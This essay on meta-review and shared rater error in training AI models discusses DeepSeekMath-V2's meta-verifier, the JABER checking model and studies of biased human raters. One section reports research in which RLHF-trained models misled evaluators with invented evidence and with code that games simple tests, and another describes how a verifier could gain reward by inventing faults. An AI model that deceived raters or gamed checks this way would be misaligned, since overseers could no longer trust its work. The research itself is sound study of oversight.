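The most developed use of meta-review in training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and checks them. Checking was hard for models at first. Those trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. A model that had to write and assess a proof together also tended to declare it correct, even when a separate checker easily found the flaw. The difference between producing and checking had to be trained into the model.

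Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that was sound overall but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a "verifier", a reviewer in the terms used so far, to write an analysis of a proof and give it a score. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward depended on how close it came to the mathematicians' score:

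score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

A verifier trained this way could learn to give accurate scores while inventing faults, because the reward formula compares only scores. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its seventh step doesn't follow. A verifier that gives it 0 but objects to a valid third step still earns the full reward.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added a "meta-verifier". Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades. They then retrained the verifier with the meta-verifier's grade as an extra factor:

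reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

The reward is the product of its terms, so it is zero if any term is zero. The table shows how this works for three correctly formatted reviews of a proof that the mathematicians scored 0.

| The verifier's review | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real gap and gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names only an invented fault and gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
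| Finds no fault and gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to a review that overlooks a fatal flaw, as its instructions require. They say that it need not solve the problem or strictly judge the proof, and that its main task is to check the faults the review reports. If the review reports none, the meta-verifier should accept that "even if there are obvious errors". The reward falls to 0 only because of the mathematicians' score.

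After the retraining, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs that Shao and colleagues had held back from training. The accuracy of its scores did not change, so it was no better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. The reasons it gave for its verdicts may have improved less than the grades indicate. The meta-verifier assigned the grades, and the verifier had just been trained to earn high grades from it, so some of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier grades highly.

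### False objections and missed errors

"Checking a review" can mean rejecting false objections or finding missed errors, which are faults that no reviewer reports. The DeepSeek design separates these two jobs. The argument that judging a review is easier than making one is convincing for false objections, because the meta-reviewer knows from each objection where to look and what to look for. It doesn't hold for missed errors, because the meta-reviewer has to search the original item for them, as the reviewer did. Shared errors are mostly missed errors, because the reviewers make them too.

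Checking objections can still be well worth doing. In the earlier example, 880 of the 1,000 first-pass labels were right and 120 were wrong, and the reviewer corrected 66 of the wrong ones. Suppose the reviewer also objects to 2 per cent of the right labels, which adds about 18 false objections. A meta-reviewer could read only the 84 or so objections. Rejecting 90 per cent of the false ones would save about 16 correct labels, while wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of the sound ones would lose about 3 corrections. The project would gain about 13 correct labels from 84 checks. In the earlier example, a meta-reviewer who checked all 1,000 labels corrected about 15, assuming they made no false objections of their own.

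This is a good result for a small amount of work. But the reviewer approved 54 wrong labels, 38 of them with shared errors. A meta-reviewer who reads only objections never sees those 54 labels.

A meta-reviewer could go further and check the reasons behind an approval. Another person can test a reason such as "I looked up the boiling point and recalculated two rows of the table", but not "looks thorough". DeepSeek's verifier is instructed to give such reasons for steps that it first doubted but then found correct. However, the meta-verifier is instructed not to assess favourable comments on the proof, so it does not use them to look for missed errors.

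### Many reviews and one filter

Defenders of meta-review can reasonably reply that it can reduce missed errors even if meta-reviewers never find any themselves. An error counts as missed only if no reviewer reports it, so a project can miss fewer by having many people review the same item and acting on any sound objection. More reviews would normally bring more false objections too, until nobody could use the results. Meta-reviewers make the extra reviews practical by removing the false objections.

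In an invented example, each reviewer notices a given error 20 per cent of the time and objects to a correct label 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A meta-reviewer, if there is one, upholds 90 per cent of sound objections and 10 per cent of false ones.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Correct labels with an objection that stands |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 80% | 5% |
| Ten reviews | 11% | 40% |
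| Ten reviews, with a meta-reviewer checking objections | 14% | 5% |

With ten reviews and no filter, two in five correct labels receive an objection. Using a meta-reviewer to filter the reviews lowers this to the rate for a single review and loses only a little of the gain in errors found.

Shao and colleagues based their automatic labelling on two observations: running the verifier more times made it more likely to catch a real fault, and confirming a reported fault was easier than finding one. They generated several independent analyses of each new proof. Whenever an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier assessed it multiple times, and the analysis counted as valid if most of the assessments confirmed the fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were valid, the proof received that score. If no analysis had found a legitimate fault, the proof received 1. The researchers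 discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but don't give a figure.

The rule for proofs without a legitimate fault can let a shared error through. Suppose a proof assumes that a function is continuous without showing it, and every analysis overlooks the gap. The meta-verifier has no objections to assess, so the proof is labelled correct. The next version of the verifier is then rewarded for accepting that proof, which could teach it to accept the same gap elsewhere. A mathematician's score could have corrected the verifier in the rounds with expert labels, but in the automatic rounds the label comes from the verifier's own analyses, which missed the gap.

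How often this happens depends on how much the reviews differ. If every review had a 40 per cent chance of noticing each error in one half of the set, and all of them missed the other half, the average catch rate would still be 20 per cent. But ten reviews would together miss about 50 per cent of the errors instead of 11 per cent, and a hundred reviews would still miss about half.

DeepSeek's results suggest that the invisible part can be small, at least in mathematics. For its hardest tests, the model wrote many proofs of each problem, reviewed each proof 64 times, and kept revising until one passed all 64 reviews or it had gone through 16 rounds. Mathematicians who assessed the best proofs judged that the model had fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates.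 Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 reviews. On problems that the model didn't fully solve, it typically found real faults in its own work.

This is the strongest evidence for the defenders' reply, because one model wrote the proofs and did all the reviewing. If shared blind spots always made unanimous approval worthless, many of the proofs that passed would have been wrong. But the contests supply only about two dozen problems, and the results don't separate the meta-verifier's contribution from the effects of better training and repeated revision. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because each step of a proof either follows or doesn't, and a careful reviewer has a fair chance of seeing which.

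Reviews from different sources should leave fewer errors unnoticed. The Decoder's *Most AI models fail at self-criticism, but OpenAI's o1-mini keeps getting better* describes a test of older models in which most did worse after criticising their own work, but all improved when they criticised one another's. The best of them, o1-mini, gained 3.3 per cent on average from self-criticism and 15.6 per cent from criticism across models. A rating project could seek similar variety by hiring reviewers with different training, or by adding AI critics if they find errors that people have missed.

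Repeating the review within one pool is a poorer substitute, and with people it is expensive. Ten ten-minute reviews at $20 an hour cost about $33 per label. This could be worth the money for errors that a tired or hurried reviewer overlooks, since another reviewer may be more alert. Repetition would help much less with a shared error like the one about the boiling point, and the project couldn't tell from ten approvals that anything was wrong unless it had tested the reviewers on planted errors (known faults inserted on purpose).

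## The case that the kind of second look matters more than the number of layers

A project could pay for a different kind of check instead of a fourth approval of the boiling-point label. It could ask someone who hasn't seen the first label to write a new one, or give a reviewer a table of boiling points by altitude.

The builders of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, asked annotators to confirm or reject one proposed label for each picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a later study in which annotators chose from several candidate labels for each object in 10,000 of the pictures. The two tasks can give different results. An annotator who is asked whether a photograph shows a ball can truthfully say yes even if the main subject is the dog beside it, but would probably mention the dog if asked to choose a label for each object.

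### A model with two hidden facts

Yang and colleagues make the argument most precisely. Their system, JABER, selects which check to run next on an existing label. Their motivating example closely resembles the boiling-point one. A rater prefers the longer but worse of two answers, and two inspectors in turn approve the label.

The project doesn't know whether the label is right, or whether a shared bias is affecting judgements of this item. In the model, a bias that is active for an item stays active through every check of it. The project can accept the label, have someone inspect it, buy a fresh label, send the item to arbitration for a final decision, or leave the item unresolved. A fresh label replaces the old one whenever the two differ.

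With one possible bias, the probability of a verdict is

P(e) = σ( e × [ (2z − 1)w + ud ] )

Here e is +1 if the verdict supports the label and −1 if it opposes the label. The label's correctness, z, is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so (2z − 1) is +1 or −1. The strength of the true signal, w, is how well this kind of check tells right from wrong when no bias interferes. The bias is active if u is 1 and inactive if u is 0, and d is how strongly it pushes the verdict towards the label. As in the formula for training reward models, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

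With w = 1 and d = 2, inspectors approve labels at the following rates.

| | Bias inactive | Bias active |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 73% | 95% |
| Label wrong | 27% | 73% |

Inspectors approve a right label without bias exactly as often as a wrong label with bias.

### Why more inspections can stop helping

Suppose the label is wrong, the bias is active, and the project is unaware of the bias. The project believes that inspectors approve 73 per cent of right labels and 27 per cent of wrong ones, so each approval multiplies the odds that the label is right by 2.7 and each objection divides them by 2.7. Ten inspections would typically produce seven approvals and three objections. If the project started 70 per cent confident in the label, it would end up 99 per cent confident, and more inspections would bring its confidence closer to 100 per cent.

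Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the bias, d, is greater than the true signal, w, so that inspectors approve the wrong label more than half the time. If the bias is weaker, most inspectors object, and the same naive calculation eventually reveals the error.

A project that knows about the bias avoids false certainty, but it may never learn whether the label is right. When d is exactly twice w, as in the table, an approval rate of 73 per cent fits two explanations equally well. Further inspections rule out the other two combinations, which would produce rates of 27 or 95 per cent, but they leave the odds between these two unchanged. The project's belief that the label is right settles at

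b∞ = b(1 − ρ) / [ b(1 − ρ) + (1 − b)ρ ]

where b is the initial probability that the label is right and ρ the initial probability that the bias is active. With b at 70 per cent and ρ at 30 per cent, this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. The belief stays there however many more inspections the project buys. If ρ is 50 per cent, the belief ends at 70 per cent, where it began. If ρ is 70 per cent, it falls to 50, because a right label would probably have had the bias in its favour and won 95 per cent approval.

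An exact match between the two approval rates would be a coincidence, but a near match causes almost as much trouble. If unbiased inspectors approve 73.1 per cent of right labels and biased inspectors approve 76.9 per cent of wrong ones, it takes about 800 inspections on average to shift the odds between the two explanations by a factor of 20. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples that number.

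Yang and colleagues found that later judges supported wrong first choices almost as often as right ones in real data from LLMBar, a public test of how well AI judges compare pairs of answers. On its deliberately misleading items, the rates were 68.5 per cent for wrong choices and 68.8 per cent for right ones. At those rates, an approval multiplies the odds that the first choice is right by only 1.004. But only 18 of the first choices were wrong, so the true rates could be further apart.

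### When a fresh label breaks the tie

A fresh label can separate the two explanations if the bias affects fresh labelling less than it affects inspection. In one of Yang and colleagues' worked examples, fresh labels have w = 1.2 and d = 0.8. A fresh label then agrees with the existing label 77 per cent of the time if the existing label is right and there is no bias, but only 40 per cent of the time if the existing label is wrong and there is bias.

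For the project whose belief had stuck at 84 per cent, one fresh label that agreed with the old one would raise the belief to 91 per cent, and one that disagreed would lower it to 68 per cent. Three fresh labels that all disagreed would lower it to 24 per cent, which no number of inspections could do. JABER's rule for replacing labels is a little odd here, because it would switch to the new label after the first disagreement, when the old one was still more likely to be right. A project could keep both labels until it had more evidence.

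Fresh labels can't show which explanation is right if the ratio of bias to true signal is the same as in inspection. With w = 1.2 and d = 2.4, a fresh label agrees with the old one 77 per cent of the time under either explanation. Fresh raters who are better at spotting the right answer can therefore fail to settle the question if the bias also sways them more, in the same proportion. This could happen with the boiling-point item, because someone who hasn't seen the old label still sees the headings and the table.

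The model uses the same formula for inspections and fresh labels. With only two possible labels, objecting to one means choosing the other, so a fresh label differs as evidence only in its values of w and d. Yang and colleagues assume that its w is at least as large as an inspection's. They prove that a check with a different ratio of bias to signal can resolve what repeated inspection can't, but not that a fresh label has a different ratio. For human raters, whether it does depends partly on how much seeing a label sways the person checking it. A table of boiling points seems more likely to change the ratio, because it bears on the fact that the raters got wrong.

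### When to stop adding reviews

A more informative check may still cost more than it is worth. JABER compares the expected cost of accepting the label now with that of buying another check and then acting on the result. The idea predates language-model judges. *TurKPF* (2014) describes TurKontrol, a system that chose whether to pay a worker to improve a piece of work, pay another to vote on whether the new version was better, or submit the result.

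A check is worth doing only if some possible result would change what the project does next. When the project believes an old label is 84 per cent likely to be right, one fresh label shouldn't change its decision. Even if the fresh label disagrees, the old one is still 68 per cent likely to be right, so the project should keep it. The fresh label could be worth collecting only as the first of several.

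Yang and colleagues also show that two projects can be equally unsure about the label and the bias yet need different checks. In both rows of the next table, the label has a 50% chance of being right and the bias has a 50% chance of being active. In the top row, the bias is nearly always active when the label is wrong and inactive when it is right. In the bottom row, the reverse is true. An inspection costs 1 unit, a fresh label 3 and arbitration 8, while a wrong final label costs 20 and an unresolved item 10. Each entry is the expected total cost if the project starts with the action shown.

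| When the bias is usually active | Accept | Inspect | Fresh label | Arbitrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the label is wrong | 10.0 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| When the label is right | 10.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 10.7 |

In the top row, inspecting is worse than accepting the label unchecked. A fresh label cuts the chance of a wrong result from 50 to about 31 per cent, which saves 3.7 units for a fee of 3. In the bottom row, inspectors approve 95 per cent of the right labels and 27 per cent of the wrong ones, so inspection, the cheaper check, is the best choice.

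Skipping review sometimes gives the lowest total cost. In one simulation, 30 per cent of labels were wrong and each mistake carried a penalty of 20 units. JABER accepted every label unchecked and still had a lower total cost than a system that ignored shared bias and spent units on checks. A developer who finds that error rate unacceptable has to set a higher penalty for mistakes.

The value of each additional check of the same kind can fall rapidly when the checkers' errors are correlated, as Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten language models judged pairs of answers, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.21. By the formula for effective votes, the ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding ten more with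 the same correlation would raise this only to about 4, and the total would stay below 5 however many were added.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how closely the labels from 32 AI models matched the spread of human opinion on three language tasks. The panel did about as well as two to four randomly chosen human labels per item. By extrapolation, it had already reached 94 to 96 per cent of what an unlimited number of similar models would achieve.

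### What the experiments tested

Yang and colleagues first tested JABER on simulated verdicts, adding up the fees for checks and the penalties for wrong or unresolved labels. JABER's total was on average 4.65 per cent lower than that of a system that tracks how likely the label is to be right and how likely the bias is to be active, but not how the two are connected. In a separate comparison, it was 10.05 per cent lower than that of a version of JABER that plans only one check ahead. Both figures come from settings where a wrong label costs 80 times as much as an inspection. At 20 times as much, the 10.05 per cent difference falls to 3.40 per cent.

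Both rivals also allow for shared bias and can buy fresh labels. The two percentages therefore measure the benefit of better bookkeeping and planning, not the gain from replacing inspections with fresh labels. A comparison with a system that ignores shared bias comes a little closer to showing that gain. With the higher penalty, JABER accepted wrong labels on 4 to 10 per cent of items, depending on the setting, compared with 11 to 17 per cent for the other system.

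The simulations generated verdicts from the model's own formula, and JABER knew the formula's parameters. To test how much this knowledge helped, Yang and colleagues gave JABER wrong values for the strength or likelihood of the biases. Its costs rose by 0.17 per cent in the median case and 4.19 per cent in the worst, so moderate mistakes in the parameters seem to do little harm. But the simulations can't show whether real raters follow the formula.

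Yang and colleagues ran a live test on 40 claims from FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check against Wikipedia. They gave 32 claims a correct initial label and 8 a wrong one. To create a shared bias, they wrote a potentially misleading background account for each claim. One language model did the inspections and a second supplied fresh labels, and both read the account. A third arbitrated without seeing the account and searched for its own evidence.

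JABER and the two rivals from the simulations got all 40 labels right, but JABER's costs were 2.67 and 16.99 per cent lower than theirs. The system that ignored shared bias made one mistake, as did a policy of always buying a fresh label. With so few claims, a difference of one mistake could easily be chance. An order of checks fixed in advance, with the option of stopping early, did exactly as well as JABER on every claim. With lower penalties, JABER cost 19 per cent more than the rival it had beaten by 2.67 per cent.

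One claim about *The Hobbit* shows what the different checks contributed. The book came out on 21 September 1937, and the claim denied this, so the initial label, "refuted", was correct. The background account gave the date as 22 September. The inspection disagreed with the correct label, and fresh labelling then replaced it with the wrong one. JABER estimated a 76 per cent chance that the new label was right and sent the claim to arbitration, which restored the correct label. Fresh labelling failed because the second model had read the same misleading account. Arbitration succeeded using evidence from elsewhere, although it also used a different model.

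The live test can't show whether hiding a label from reviewers helps, because none of the models saw the label, even in what Yang and colleagues call inspection. Each model judged the claim, and software compared its verdict with the label. The test also can't estimate how human raters would behave, because all the judges were language models and the researchers planted the bias.

An experiment with health questions separates the effect of fresh judgement from that of better evidence more cleanly. The same language model gave fresh answers to 40 questions under two conditions. It was right 92.5 per cent of the time when given a passage supporting the correct answer, and 80 per cent of the time when also given a passage supporting the opposite answer. Both sets of answers were fresh, so the evidence made the difference. But the researchers used the answer key to choose the helpful passage,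 which a rating project couldn't do.

The health questions also show that JABER's reliance on known parameters can cause problems. From 20 practice questions, Yang and colleagues estimated that the model would be right 73 per cent of the time with both passages. Under JABER, this was too low to justify buying a fresh label, so every item was left unresolved. At the true rate of 80 per cent, buying fresh labels would have been better as long as each cost no more than three inspections.

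To estimate how strongly a bias affects each kind of check, a project needs some items with known correct answers. If the same raters supply those answers, their shared errors look like correct labels and the estimated bias comes out too small. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples for this purpose. A project that has such a set can use JABER's calculations, but the set has to come from a source that doesn't share the raters' habits.

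### The reply on behalf of inspection

Defenders of inspection can answer that it takes less time, and that it is good enough when most errors are particular to one rater. The time saved is clearest when a label takes a lot of work to make. According to *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), annotators on an earlier project took 25.5 seconds to draw a box around an object in a photograph and 9.0 seconds to verify one. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016), a yes-or-no check of a computer-proposed box took 1.6 seconds. But the advantage depends on the tools. For Open Images, a faster way of drawing reduced the time for a new box to 7.4 seconds, less than the earlier project had spent on verifying one.

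Inspecting preference labels instead of making fresh ones saves less. The rater chooses with one click, and most of the work is reading the two answers and checking their facts, which a careful inspector also has to do. In the experiment with health questions, a fresh label cost only 1.3 per cent more in language model fees than an inspection. If inspecting a preference label is much quicker than making one, the inspector has probably skipped some of the reading.

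Inspection can also help when fresh labels are unreliable. Yang and colleagues examined ratings of how relevant passages were to search questions. Follow-up AI judges supported right labels 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so their verdicts helped locate mistakes. But the replacement labels, which a model supplied, contained more mistakes than the originals. A project in that position would do better to use inspection to find doubtful items and send those to someone more reliable.

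Facebook has used repeated review successfully. Its CLARA system estimates how reliable each reviewer is and requests another review only when confidence in a decision is too low (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020, *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation*). It needed up to 20 per cent fewer reviews than majority voting. In simulations with a strong shared bias, JABER's costs were only about 2 per cent lower than a CLARA-based policy's when neither could buy fresh labels.

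A rule that stops when confidence is high will still tend to stop early on shared errors, because reviewers agree on the wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that reviewers' mistakes are often correlated on difficult items and said they were extending CLARA to account for this.

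The case for inspection is strongest at the first check and weakens with each later one. In the earlier example, 80 of 1,000 labels have idiosyncratic errors and 40 have shared ones. Suppose fresh raters from the same pool catch 80 per cent of the idiosyncratic errors, as the inspectors do, but catch 40 per cent of the shared errors, compared with the inspectors' 5 per cent. Suppose also that someone always settles disagreements correctly. The last column shows the price at which a fresh label would cost as much per error caught as an inspection.

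| Next check | Caught by inspection | Caught by fresh labels | Break-even price of a fresh label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 66 | 80 | 1.2 inspections |
| After one inspection | 15 | 28 | 1.9 inspections |
| After two inspections | 4 | 17 | 3.9 inspections |

Under JABER's default, a fresh label costs as much as three inspections. At that price, fresh labels would be worse value than inspections for the first review and the meta-review, and better value only after that. If they cost about the same as inspections, as they may for preference labels, they would be better value at every stage. However, the example assumes that inspectors miss most shared errors because they tend to accept the label they are shown. If they miss them because nearly everyone in the pool would make the same mistake without seeing a label, paying extra for fresh labels would gain nothing.

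## How much of rater error is shared

The earlier examples assumed, for illustration, that a third of first-pass errors are shared. The value of another check by raters from the same pool depends heavily on that share, and studies of real raters suggest that it varies widely between kinds of mistake.

### When a common judgement counts as an error

If a label only records what raters prefer, the whole population of raters can't be wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of them prefer a half-page answer to a two-sentence one because they enjoy reading it more. The label marking the longer answer as preferred is then correct, and a meta-reviewer who agrees only confirms it. One rater can still click the wrong button, but the population can be wrong only if the label is meant to match something besides the raters' own preferences.

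Developers usually want labels to reflect more than what raters like, such as whether an answer is true, whether a program works, or whether the user will be glad of the advice a year later. If a user's business plan is hopeless, a label that rewards praise for it is a poor guide to the user's interest, even though the user and every rater may enjoy the praise. A reference book can settle the boiling point of water, and a test run can show whether a program works. A user's later interest is harder to establish, so claims that raters share an error about it are less certain.

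Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't record a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no view, and often answer differently the next time. Such errors are mostly random. A rater who misreads the guidelines is harder to detect. If the developers use "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and the rater takes it to mean informative, the rater will keep giving the same answers, and a consistency test won't catch the mistake. Raters with the same training could all misread the word this way, and every label would still record a sincere preference.

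Unreliable raters can also lean in the same direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and the average rating moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any large group would flip some close verdicts by chance, so the shift in the average is the better evidence that these annotators leaned one way, though neither figure shows whose ratings were right.

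### A trial with people who judge reviews

The closest direct test of meta-review comes from scientific publishing. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) recruited 7,740 participants in NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, to grade the reviews of its papers. The graders included the papers' authors, fellow reviewers, the senior people who oversee reviewing, and people with no connection to the paper.

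In one part of the study, the researchers took a review of each of ten papers and padded it by repeating the form's headings and the reviewer's own summary and pasting in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding anything useful. They then randomly gave each of 458 outsiders either the original or the padded version of one review. The originals averaged 3.73 points out of 7, and the padded versions averaged 4.29. Among the separate criteria, "coverage" rose the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new.

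Graders were randomly assigned a version, so the padding must have caused the rise. This is an error that meta-reviewers share, and it comes from the same habit that misled everyone in the boiling-point example. Seniority gave little protection. The 124 graders who oversaw reviewing elsewhere at the conference scored padded reviews 0.39 points higher, compared with 0.58 for the 334 ordinary reviewers, and that difference could be due to chance.

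It is less clear how many graders had the habit, because each saw only one version. Every grader may have added about half a point for the padding, or just over a quarter may have added two points while the rest ignored it. In the second case, a meta-reviewer from the same pool would often avoid the mistake.

Authors showed a different bias, in favour of reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs of reviews in which the same author had graded one review that recommended accepting the paper and one that recommended rejecting it. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had similar grades from people other than the authors. On average, authors gave the favourable review 4.65 points and the unfavourable one 3.24. Other graders showed no strong trend of this kind. People with a stake in the outcome make this error, so someone without that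 stake could catch it. Something similar might happen in a rating company if a lead gets a bigger bonus for overturning fewer of the team's labels.

The graders also made many idiosyncratic judgements. Two people who graded the same two reviews ranked them in opposite orders 28 per cent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had ranked them at random. The rate on individual criteria was 28 to 32 per cent, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for people reviewing papers at the 2016 conference. This is some evidence against the claim that judging a review is easier than writing one, although the two groups used different criteria.

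To see where the variation came from, Goldberg and colleagues fitted a simple model:

score = quality of the review + leniency of the grader + remainder

When outsiders grade reviews, the quality term accounts for about a third of the variance in scores, the grader's leniency for 15 per cent, and the residual for half. Most of the variation therefore depends on who grades the review and how that person judges it. Some of this variation is honest disagreement about what makes a review good.

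The "quality" term, however, is whatever the graders' scores have in common. If every grader gives a padded review an extra half point, that half point becomes part of the quality term. Goldberg and colleagues could detect the length bias only because they changed the length of reviews while keeping the substance fixed.

Graders also respond to real quality. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers sent out a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws for review and asked editors to rate the reviews. Reviews that reported more of the flaws tended to get somewhat higher ratings. The NeurIPS graders were volunteers who knew their scores had no consequences, and they might have looked harder at the padding if the scores had mattered.

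### Confident and persuasive answers

The best-known studies of blind spots in raters of language models date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones, but human habits have probably changed less. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers in an ordinary, cautious or assertive tone. Several crowdworkers looked for errors in each answer and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The researchers then checked a sample of about 60 answers in each tone themselves.

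| Tone of the answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers | Largest share the crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column assumes that every error the crowdworkers reported was real. On that assumption, they missed at least four out of five errors in ordinary answers. Because these are majority verdicts, an error goes unreported only when about half the raters or more overlook it, so most of the missed errors were shared. The samples are small, and the order of the researchers' three rates could be due to chance. But if the true error rate for ordinary answers were half what the researchers found, the majority would still have missed at least 58 per cent of the errors.

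The usual quality checks would not have revealed the raters' shared errors. In a related experiment in the same study, raters marked down answers to a different request, which the researchers had slipped in, more than 97 per cent of the time, so they were paying attention. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Hosking and colleagues call good. But raters who seldom report a factual error will agree with one another on most answers.

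Many of the missed errors may come from haste rather than false belief. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, at a median of just over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes reading both answers and looking for seven kinds of error. Raters choosing the better answer overall may check even less. Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with the errors that other raters had marked, and found that a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did. Assertive answers also tended to get higher scores.

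In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains against such weaknesses. They used two small models, with about 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. The table shows how often these evaluators approved wrong work before and after RLHF.

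| Task and source of the reward | Wrong work approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' work hardly became more accurate. On the question-answering task, the trained models wrote more consistent arguments and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. On the programming task, the trained model produced tangled code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator would typically write but failed the full set of tests.

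These rates put a lower limit on how many of the errors were shared. If no wrong answer had fooled more than half the evaluators, the average approval rate could not have exceeded 50 per cent. An average of 65.1 per cent therefore means that at least 30 per cent of the wrong answers fooled a majority, and an average of 70.2 per cent means that at least 40 per cent did. The approval rates before training, and both rates for programs, are below 50 per cent, so they give no such minimum. Error rates rose for 71, 76 and 90 per cent of the evaluators in the three settings, so the weakness was not confined to a few gullible people.

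More time might have removed many of the errors. The texts were about 5,000 tokens long, or several thousand words, which few people can read in three minutes. The correct answers came from small panels of people who had no time limit.

Whether ordinary RLHF produces such misleading answers is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the model in the questions task received only the beginning of each text. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the text at all. A model trained this way can get more reward by sounding convincing but has almost no way to learn to be right.

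Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that human judges with little time can't check a long article either.

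The criticism is strong about training but weaker against the evidence about raters, because the human evaluators had the passage in front of them and still approved the wrong answers. A better training setup would probably give raters fewer such answers to judge, but it wouldn't make them better at spotting one.

### Errors that the next rater would catch

The main evidence that errors are idiosyncratic comes from Yeh and colleagues' re-examination of Anthropic's public preference labels. On 7.1 per cent of items, none of their eight reward models agreed with the label, and on another 18.7 per cent only one to three did. Together these items make up more than a quarter of the data, with a larger share in the harmlessness part (39 per cent) than in the helpfulness part (21 per cent).

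A label that the models dispute may still be correct. Yeh and colleagues asked three new annotators to judge 160 items and explain their choices. They identified six sources of unreliability. The table shows how common each source was in three types of problem item. The last column is an inference from their descriptions.

| Source | Label contradicted by all eight models and most new annotators | Both answers bad | New annotators disagreed | Would other raters repeat the error? |
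|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% | Rarely |
| Question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% | There may be no error |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% | Only if the pool shares a misreading |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% | Only if the pool shares a wrong threshold |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% | Yes, if the form forces a choice |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% | Yes, if the form forces a choice |

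The forced choices are an unusual kind of shared error because they come from the rating form rather than from a shared preference. If both answers explain how to cheat in an exam, raters may split evenly over which is less harmful, but the form makes every rater choose one. A meta-reviewer who has to use the same form can't correct this, but the developer can fix it at once by adding a "both are bad" option, as Yeh and colleagues recommend.

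Most of the contradicted labels are plain mislabelling, but the way these labels were selected almost guarantees this. Yeh and colleagues counted only labels that a majority of the new annotators rejected, which excludes any error the new annotators would also have made. The 64 per cent is therefore a share of only the errors that new annotators can catch.

The reward models could also miss shared errors. They were trained on other preference data, and if the people or models behind that data also favoured long answers, all eight might agree with a label that wrongly favoured a long answer. The item would then be counted among the 37 per cent on which every model agreed with the label. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not match people's true preferences.

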